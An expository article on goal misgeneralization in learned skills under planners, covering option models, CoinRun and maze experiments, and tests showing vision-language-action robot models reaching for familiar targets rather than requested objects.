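# Learned Skills That Pursue the Wrong Goal, and the Plans Built on Them

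## Skills, planners and misgeneralized goals

Many robots and software agents divide their work between a planner, which chooses what to do next, and a set of learned skills, which carry it out. A skill is a reusable behaviour, such as "pick up the bottle" or "open the drawer", that lasts many time steps but that the planner can call as a single action. This division lets a system reach new goals by putting familiar skills in a new order. It also means the result can be wrong even when the planner reasons soundly towards the right goal and every skill runs smoothly, because one of the skills may have learned to produce a different outcome from the one the plan depends on.

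Suppose a kitchen robot has to fry an egg. Its plan begins with three steps: pick up the oil bottle, carry it to the pan, and pour. During training, the oil always stood to the left of the stove, but now the vinegar is there and the oil is on the right. The arm reaches left, grips the vinegar firmly and lifts it. The planner moves on to the next two steps, and the robot pours vinegar into the hot pan. Every step would have been correct if the "pick up the oil bottle" skill had picked up the oil.

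The kitchen example is invented, but experiments have produced grasps much like the one in it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The experimenters swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five models then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, which was now where the other object stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, though it reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes. These tests had no planner above the skill, so they support only the first half of the kitchen example, which concerns the skill itself.

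### Options and option models

The standard formal description of a skill is the option, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more of it. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π gives the probability of each low-level action in each state. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door may start wherever a door is present, has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the agent recognizes that the door is open.

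The planner picks an option whose initiation set includes the current state. The option's policy then selects actions one at a time, and after each action β determines whether the option stops or continues. When it stops, the planner picks again. AI researchers had been grouping actions into larger units since the early 1970s. The advance in 1999 was to treat these units with nearly the same mathematics as single actions, so that existing planning and learning methods carry over to them.

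To plan with options, an agent needs to predict what each one will do. This prediction is the option model, and it has two parts. The first is the expected reward r(s, o), which is the discounted total that option o collects between starting in state s and stopping. The second covers where the option ends:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o stops in s′ after exactly k steps, having started in s)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. Because of it, the entries for all the possible end states add up to less than one, so this is a discounted distribution and not an ordinary one. With γ = 0.9, an option that is certain to end with the oil in hand after ten steps has an entry of about 0.35 for that state. If it took twenty steps, the entry would be about 0.12. Likelihood and delay go into a single number, and the planner can use that number directly to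 compute the value of a state:

V(s) = maxₒ [ r(s, o) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, describe an option model as predicting how the option will end, how long it will take, and how much reward will come in along the way. In their example of buying cinema tickets online, there is a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that the show is sold out, and a 2% chance that the website hangs. A planner with such a model can go straight to the predicted outcome without simulating the clicks. It can also ignore many details, just as someone planning a dinner can skip to the plate of cooked pasta without keeping track of whether the tap is running.

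The saving depends on the prediction being right. Sutton and colleagues show that a plan built from options achieves its planned value if the option models are correct. A model that predicts "oil in hand" is correct in the training kitchen but wrong in the rearranged one, so the guarantee does not apply there.

Current robot systems fit the same scheme more loosely. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a vision-language model plans by issuing short written commands to a VLA. The paper treats the VLA as the option's policy and adds a rule for when control returns to the planner. The control loop has no explicit option model. The planner chooses a command based on the images and the task description, and any expectation about what the command will achieve is implicit in that choice.

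### In what sense a skill is cached

When choosing an action, a planner works out where each candidate would lead. A learned policy instead stores responses to kinds of states, acquired through earlier learning. The skill is cached in the sense that running it requires no new calculation of consequences. The stored response is fast and takes little computation, but it does not change by itself when the facts that made it a good response change.

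*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives an example of this with a simulated learner in a maze. Through long experience, the learner acquires a stored policy of moving away from one corner. A larger reward then appears in that corner, which the learner discovers by starting nearby. The value it assigns to its original starting point still doesn't include the new reward, because that value is based on the old policy, which never leads to the corner. Correcting it would require more exploration and relearning.

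*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) proposes something similar about people. In its example, a goal-directed system decides to eat at the restaurant across the road and then triggers a stored sequence of going to the crossing, looking left and crossing. The system does not evaluate the outcomes of the individual steps any further until the sequence ends. In the paper's experiment, fifteen people pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines and then pressed a second key to play it. After a rewarded trial, people who repeated their first key press also tended to repeat the second, even when that first press had brought up the other machine.

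Options are only partly comparable to Dezfouli and Balleine's habits. Those habits are open-loop, meaning that the movements run in a fixed order whatever happens in between. An option is closed-loop, so its policy takes in the current state at every step, and a reaching skill can correct for a nudged arm or steer around a cup. But correcting a movement is different from checking that it still serves the plan. If the policy never came to depend on which bottle stands on the left, feedback will guide the gripper accurately to the left bottle even when it holds vinegar. Caching does not by itself cause this error, since a stored policy that depended on the bottle's identity would fetch the oil from anywhere.

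### Nominal effect, realized effect and stopping

A skill's nominal effect is the outcome it is meant to bring about, here the oil bottle in the gripper. Its realized effect is the outcome it actually brings about in the present situation, here the vinegar bottle in the gripper. In the training kitchen the two are the same, so nobody has a reason to distinguish them.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, have a formal counterpart to this pair. They give each option an "intent", a probability distribution over the courses of events that running the option in a given state should produce. They then compare it with the distribution the option really produces there:

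d( P_intent(τ | s, o), P_actual(τ | s, o) ) ≤ ζ

Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and d is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. For the oil-fetching skill, the distance could be near 0 in the old layout and 1 in the new one. The match depends on the state as well as the option, so a skill with an excellent record can still have a distance of 1 in the next room. Khetarpal and colleagues also bound how much value an agent can lose by planning with intents in place of true outcomes. The bound grows in proportion to the largest mismatch over all states and options, so a single bad pairing is enough to weaken it.

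A plan links skills by the effects they are supposed to have. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) describes how the effects of one skill must establish the conditions that the next one requires. For example, a robot can carry a book only if its grasp has left it holding the book. Quartey points out that a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding it.

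A skill can stop without having succeeded, because the definition of an option doesn't tie its termination condition, β, to success. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot docking with its battery charger, where the option stops when the robot has docked but also when it strays outside the region where the policy applies. They also allow time-outs, which end an option whatever state it has reached. Hu and colleagues compare three stopping rules for robots. Two of them use a fixed timer or the planner's estimate of how long the command should take, and only the third, a success detector, checks whether the skill has done what the command asked.

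*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows that a robot can complete a movement without accomplishing the task. When the requested salad dressing was removed from the scene, the robot model still made its grasping motion where the dressing usually stood. If a timer ended the skill, the planner would regain control as usual, with nothing in the gripper.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

A hand that closes on air and a hand that closes on vinegar both fail to produce the nominal effect, but the second movement looks more purposeful. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, after training on correct feedback. The unintended goal is typically a proxy, meaning a feature or outcome that accompanied the intended goal during training. The term has two standard definitions, which do not always cover the same cases.

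Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for reinforcement learning. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment while its behaviour is better explained by some goal than by none, as with their agent in the video game CoinRun, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. To make "better explained" precise, they compare two probabilities for the trajectories the policy produces:

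p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agent is the probability of a trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function R, averaged over a prior η on reward functions. Similarly, p_device is the trajectory's probability if it came from a "device", an unoptimized policy d, averaged over a prior on such policies. Goal misgeneralization requires that test reward is low and that p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

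Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a small gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. The middle columns of the results below are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable trajectory.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
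| Goal has moved; goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start has moved; gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is a simplified version of the oil bottle example. The policy fails but looks just as goal-directed as the one that always succeeds. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable as problems get larger, so for a robot arm the definition can only guide judgement.

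In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) propose a definition meant to cover any learning system. They count a model as *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour as *consistent with* a goal if, without any tuning, the behaviour can be viewed as achieving that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their definition of capability provisional.

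The extra condition matters for robots. Suppose an arm has trained in a single layout and could not pick up the oil anywhere else, even after some tuning. Its confident reach to the left might count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it would be a failure of capability. Of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object, so it clearly had some of the required ability. We can't tell from the wrong grasps alone whether the other five did. Shah and colleagues' definition does have a practical advantage for VLAs, which learn largely from demonstrations and may have no training reward to consult.

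### Capability failures and wrong rewards

In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently towards any goal. Shah and colleagues showed both this and goal misgeneralization in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing. Similarly, a robot that freezes in front of the stove leaves the pan empty, while a competent robot with the wrong goal fills it with vinegar.

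A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent lacks skill or is competently pursuing the wrong goal, so experimenters look at what the agent achieved instead. The tests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) include distinguishing situations, where the proxy and the intended outcome differ. When policies scored badly there, the researchers also measured how well they did by the proxy, and how well they did in ordinary situations where the two agree. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a simpler check on a robot that puts a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different fruit, the arm went for the original one in 10 of 10 episodes, and its movements stayed "competent and directed".

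A misspecified reward can also produce this wrong grasp. If the designers had rewarded the arm for closing its gripper to the left of the stove, taking the vinegar would earn the full reward, and the reward itself would be at fault. If they rewarded it only for holding the oil, the feedback was always correct but incomplete, because in a kitchen where the oil never moves, "take the oil" and "take what stands on the left" earn identical rewards. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the unwanted behaviour scores highly on the training reward, as it does when the reward is misspecified, or poorly, as it does under goal misgeneralization. Scoring the vinegar grasp with the original reward would therefore show which had happened.

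Neither definition requires the skill to search through possible futures or to represent its goal. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, and Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs its own optimization process. The concept can therefore apply to a cached skill. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour, and the description is useful to the extent that it predicts what the system will do next.

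There is some evidence that it does. Brown and Young (2026) use the term in the same sense. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They then put the agents in mazes containing pairs of objects, 276 pairings in all, including colours and shapes that no agent had met in training. A single score per object for each agent was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing, although nothing in the training had required consistent preferences. Their agents had no separate planner. Neither definition by itself settles whether an agent with a planner counts as misgeneralizing when only its skill has the wrong goal.

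## How a skill learns a proxy for its intended outcome

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the reward it collects, and imitation learning adjusts it according to how closely it matches demonstrations. Neither method takes into account why the policy does well, so if the oil is always left of the stove during training, neither can favour a policy that fetches the oil over one that fetches whatever is in that spot.

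In Shah and colleagues' general account, training searches for parameters that score well on the training data, but two settings of the parameters can both score well there and still produce different behaviour elsewhere. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of an architecture and a learning algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others.

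A simple illustration has no neural network. An assistant books flights for Alice by giving each flight a score, a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns from two past choices. Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight on offer, which happened to fly at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce both choices, although they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. With those weights, the assistant next books the flight Alice would like least.

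Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to build robust ability. An agent trained in only one fixed maze tends to memorize a series of moves and fails at everything when the maze changes, which is a capability failure. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training and separate from it later. Most real tasks meet both conditions, since they need varied training and are full of proxies.

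These conditions are not sufficient, because the learner may instead find the policy that pursues the intended goal, which also scores well in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore attribute the outcome mainly to inductive bias. They expect a proxy to win when it is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often than the real goal. For instance, "left of the stove" might be easier to learn than the look of an oil bottle if bottles vary and the stove doesn't.

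### CoinRun and the effect of a few moved coins

In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. The game generated 100,000 training levels, which varied a great deal, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, as it had learned to do.

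"Run to the end" could mean moving right or heading for the wall. To find out which, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. (The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall instead.)

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm. When the coin could lie anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

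The 2% figure is specific to CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested smaller and larger shares of levels that separate the proxy from the intended outcome, using three simpler maze tasks. In the first, the proxy was a corner that usually held the cheese, and ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels separated the two. The figure was similar in a task with keys and chests. In the third task, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, and about 1% was enough to keep agents from following it.

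The paper also has a theorem that explains why there should be a threshold at all. Let α be the share of training levels in which proxy and goal come apart, and scale the rewards so that no level is worth more than 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum, say within ε of it. The proxy policy is then an acceptable result of training whenever

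average loss ≤ α ≤ ε

The theorem shows that training can end with the proxy, but not how often it will. It also shows why a handful of unusual examples may change nothing, because if getting them wrong lowers performance by less than the shortfall training allows, training does little to correct the mistakes. Minimax regret training, the paper's proposed alternative, works by making such examples more frequent.

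### Cheese in the corner, and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues also ran two maze experiments. In the first, an agent controlling a mouse was trained to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide even in training.

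In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was no longer a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). If the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), traced such agents' apparent preference for colour over shape to how they happened to learn to detect the goal. It trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. An agent receives its image as three grids of brightness, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid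 will see a yellow gem there and hardly any trace of a red line, so it goes to the gem. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others that differed only in their random seed still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that the original experiment shrank its images so much that lines vanished from the agent's view about half the time, and gems about 20% of the time. The choice of grid did not fully explain the agents' preferences. Across agents, the preference between a green line and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. Two copies of a skill trained on the same data with different random seeds may reach the same training score but rely on different proxies, so testing one copy does not settle how the other will behave.

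### Why narrow training favours proxies

CoinRun's 100,000 training levels varied in almost every way, but the coin was always at the end, so an agent that learned to go to the end would always get the reward. This problem is often worse for skills, because people collect their training data in a few settings, with a fixed camera and a short list of tasks.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes that many groups collected separately. They found that each collection varies little and overlaps little with the others. They then worked out what this does to a learner. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and let v be what doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose there are two equally large collections that have no values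 of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each collection. The normalized mutual information between u and v, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy (the amount of variation, in bits) of u and of v within both collections. If each collection has a single task filmed from a single viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. It never reaches zero, because the viewpoint still reveals which collection an image came from, and hence which tasks are possible. To remove the link altogether, the collections have to share something.

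A test on a real robot arm supported this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a VLA with broad earlier training, on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing one viewpoint with one object and its instruction. When they combined the viewpoint from one set with the instruction from the other, the robot tended to do the task that went with the viewpoint, and it succeeded at the requested task only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints removed the shortcut and raised success to 75%. In simulation, however, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced a smaller VLA's success on new combinations to zero.

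A skill can learn a proxy when its training episodes are too short, as well as when they are too alike. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could gather shields for protection. In its 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so gathering shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters early but kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake. A skill trained only on short episodes could easily miss the situations where pursuing the proxy differs from pursuing the goal.

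*Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent's behaviour can help create the misleading correlations it comes to rely on, an effect called policy confounding. As *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains, the resulting shortcuts work along the agent's usual trajectories but fail on other trajectories through the same environment. Suppose a robot always comes to the stove from the fridge, so the oil is always on its left. If a planner now sends it there from the sink, the oil is on its right, and the robot will miss it if it has learned to reach left. Planners are likely to start skills from unusual places because their purpose is to put skills in new orders.

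Some narrowness comes from the way a skill's goal is defined. Algorithms that discover options often set subgoals that specify every aspect of the state. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, point out that such options apply only in small regions, so the agent needs more and more of them. Their algorithm picks a small set of relevant features for each subgoal, and the resulting options generalize broadly. The choice of features is important because leaving out the position of the cups from "oil in hand" makes a skill more useful, but keeping the bottle's position and leaving out its contents would turn the proxy into the subgoal.

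### What survives when an agent is retrained

Developers often train a skill in stages and adapt it to new tasks, so its proxies may come from an earlier stage. Brown and Young studied this with the 108 maze agents already mentioned. Twelve of them each learned to reach one object, which was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that then learned to reach a red or black object in a second stage, sometimes the same one as before. Each stage lasted 3 million steps in randomly generated mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a small penalty for every other step. The tests added green and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects, and each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 pairings.

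The agents' choices were coherent enough for a single score per object to predict them, much as chess ratings predict games:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairings at a time and tested them on the rest. The success rate was 89.73%, excluding near-ties. This figure covers all 298 agents in the study, including 190 trained under additional conditions, most of them with a distracting object in the maze.

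Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond was an exception and went mainly for red things. The general pattern seems to contradict the yellow gem result, but the colours used may explain the difference. Red, green and blue each appear in only one of the three colour grids, so no object could be mistaken for another in the way that a yellow one can.

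Agents kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent favoured that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other features. An agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross favoured crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the stages also mattered in such cases.

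### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features form a list φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The object's value is v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. The probability that the agent reaches the goal object, when the only alternative is to reach nothing, is

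Π = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The simulated training then raises the following objective step by step:

J = Π + τ h(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is an entropy term, largest when Π is one half, which keeps the value from growing for ever, and τ sets its strength. For a second stage, the simulation carries on from the w that the first stage left behind. The slope of the objective is

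∇J = (1 − τv) Π(1 − Π) Sᵀφ

The numbers change only in the direction given by the current goal's features, so nothing in the second stage specifically erases an old goal. Learning stops once v reaches 1/τ, so little is left to learn if a shared feature already gives the new goal a high value.

A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose everything starts at zero, all features learn equally fast without affecting one another, and τ = 0.5, so training stops at a value of 2. These numbers are chosen for simplicity and are not the fitted ones.

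| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent in the second row has learned its new task as well as the agent in the third row. But when both objects are present, in the model it goes to the old goal about 59% of the time and to the new one about 36%. The second stage never included a red diamond, so training never penalized the agent for pursuing one.

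The fitted model has 57 parameters, shared by the 298 agents. Its average error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing at random and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up a value for each feature. A version that used only the last training stage did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153, so order had only a small effect overall. The model also predicted two-stage agents fairly well when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents, with an error of 0.185.

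These results come from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. Each agent used only one random seed, which is a limitation given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds.

Brown and Young's agents were not skills under a planner, so applying their results to a retrained skill is an inference. Suppose the oil-fetching skill actually reaches for whatever is on the left, and its owner retrains it to fetch salt in a kitchen where the salt stands on the left. The skill succeeds from the first episode, so its training does little to teach it what salt looks like. Similarly, some agents in the mazes lost no reward when their goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. If the salt stood on the right instead, the skill would have to learn something new, but it might still tend to reach for the oil when both were in view, and its new name, "fetch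 the salt", would describe only the last stage of its training.

How strongly this applies to large robot models is uncertain. π0 learned a new shortcut during fine-tuning despite its broad earlier training, so later training can also have a large effect. A sensible check for any retrained skill is to run it with its old target in the scene, because success at the new task alone wouldn't show whether the skill still pursues the old goal.

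## Evidence from robot skills that follow written instructions

Researchers have run much the same test on vision-language-action models (VLAs), leaving a robot's old target in view and asking it for something else. VLAs suit this test because one network holds many skills and the written instruction determines which one it uses.

### How a VLA turns an instruction into movement

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. The network receives each camera image as a grid of small patches and the instruction as a series of words or word fragments. Each patch, word or fragment becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In a process called attention, the network updates each token with information from the others, giving some of them more weight. The token for "bottle" can therefore take in information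 from the patches that show a bottle.

The last stage produces movements. *MemBodied* (2026) describes the main designs. RT-2 and OpenVLA write movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words, while π0 has a separate "action expert" that generates a short sequence of continuous movements. The action expert begins with random noise and refines it step by step:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

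Here A is the sequence of movements and o contains the camera images and the instruction. The network predicts v, the direction in which A should change, as τ goes from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished movements) in steps of δ. π0.5 takes ten such steps to produce ten actions, carries out the first five, and then takes new camera images.

Developers then fine-tune the network on demonstrations of the tasks they want. In the tests below, the experimenters supplied the instructions without using a planner.

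### Why robot data invites proxies

When operators repeat one task many times in one fixed scene, the scene gives the instruction away, as Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce*. A cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". They express the problem as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the camera view v. I(ℓ; a | v) measures how strongly the action a depends on the instruction, given that view. If each scene has only one task, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, so I(ℓ; a | v) must be too. A model can then learn almost nothing from the demonstrations about whether the instruction matters.

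Objects also tend to keep their places, which creates a second proxy. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, note that the demonstrations for a given instruction usually follow a narrow family of movements. For a model such as π0.5, the prediction that best fits the demonstrations is an average:

v* = E[ a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ ]

In this formula, a is the demonstrated movement, a₀ is the starting noise, aₜ is a mixture of the two at stage t, and s is the scene. If the instruction alone almost determines a, leaving out s hardly changes the average, so a model that looks up a familiar movement by its instruction fits the data about as well as one that finds the object. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change this. When Chen and colleagues trained on between 25% and 100% of the original data, success with swapped objects or changed requests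 was always at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. In its Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item into a basket. In the demonstrations for each item, that item starts in one of two fixed places. The standard test repeats the training tasks with tiny shifts in the objects' positions, so a model can score above 90% by relying on either proxy.

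### Success without instructions

Lian and colleagues measured how well a robot can perform tasks using the scene alone. They trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and compared it with one trained normally. The first row below comes from RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks.

| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
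| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene, so a robot can't tell from the view which task to do. In the other tests, a robot could do nearly as well without ever having read an instruction.

Lian and colleagues conclude that VLAs degenerate into policies that ignore language, but their experiment shows only that instructions are mostly unnecessary in these tests, not that a model trained with them ignores them. The normally trained model must have used instructions to reach 97.4% on Goal. On SimplerEnv, whose simulated scenes look different from the training data, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while a normally trained model of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time.

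*LIBERO-PRO* tested models that had been trained with instructions. When the experimenters removed the salad dressing, the arm grasped at air. When they replaced it with alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, the arm took the soup. They also replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement as before and went for the dressing. They attributed such behaviour to "rote memorization". However, these examples don't show how often the behaviour occurs. The test with nonsense instructions also doesn't show what the arm would do if someone asked for a different object, because a nonsense instruction gives it no other goal to pursue.

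Other measurements show that the words do matter, even in the Object suite. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, hid the instruction from a trained π0, and its success there fell from 98% to 11%. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced π0.5's instructions with unrelated random sentences, which lowered its success from 98.2% to 64.9%. But when they replaced only the nouns with random ones, π0.5 still did the original task 96.6% of the time. In a familiar scene, then, the robot needed something resembling an instruction, but the object's name made little difference.

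### Asking for another object in the same scene

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues left each scene unchanged but asked the robot for a different object. Each of the ten scenes in the Object suite contained the original target and five other objects, all visible and within reach, so the robot had a sensible alternative to the original target. They asked for each of the five other objects in turn. They also ran the test on real robots in six scenes.

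They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In the results below, "went for" means the arm made a committed approach to an object or tried to handle it, and "completed" means it finished the task with that object.

| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Completed with requested object | Went for original target | Completed with original target |
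|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In between 86.5% and 98.3% of the simulated trials, the arm went to the original target. It usually finished the job, so its movements were not clumsy or confused. Learning to predict the scene didn't help, as the two world-action models were among those that followed the new request least often.

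One possible explanation is that the new request gets lost inside the network. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal states. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both VLAs, before and after fine-tuning. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because the probes read the states of the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, and so would fail only if the network had erased the word. Jiang and colleagues also caution that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

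They found two other signs that the request had little influence. They estimated that instruction tokens supplied 26–28% of what π0.5's action expert drew from its inputs on LIBERO, and about 10% on the real robot. Also, before fine-tuning, instructions naming the same object produced similar internal states in the model, but afterwards the states in the middle layers were similar mainly when the scene was the same. Neither finding establishes what caused the wrong grasps.

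### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

A robot that reaches for a familiar place could be responding to the scene or to the instruction. Suppose someone in the kitchen asks for the salt. A robot using a scene shortcut reaches for the spot where it has always picked something up in this kitchen, while one using an instruction shortcut reaches for the spot where the salt used to stand. Swapping two objects can't distinguish the two shortcuts, because both then lead to the requested object's old place.

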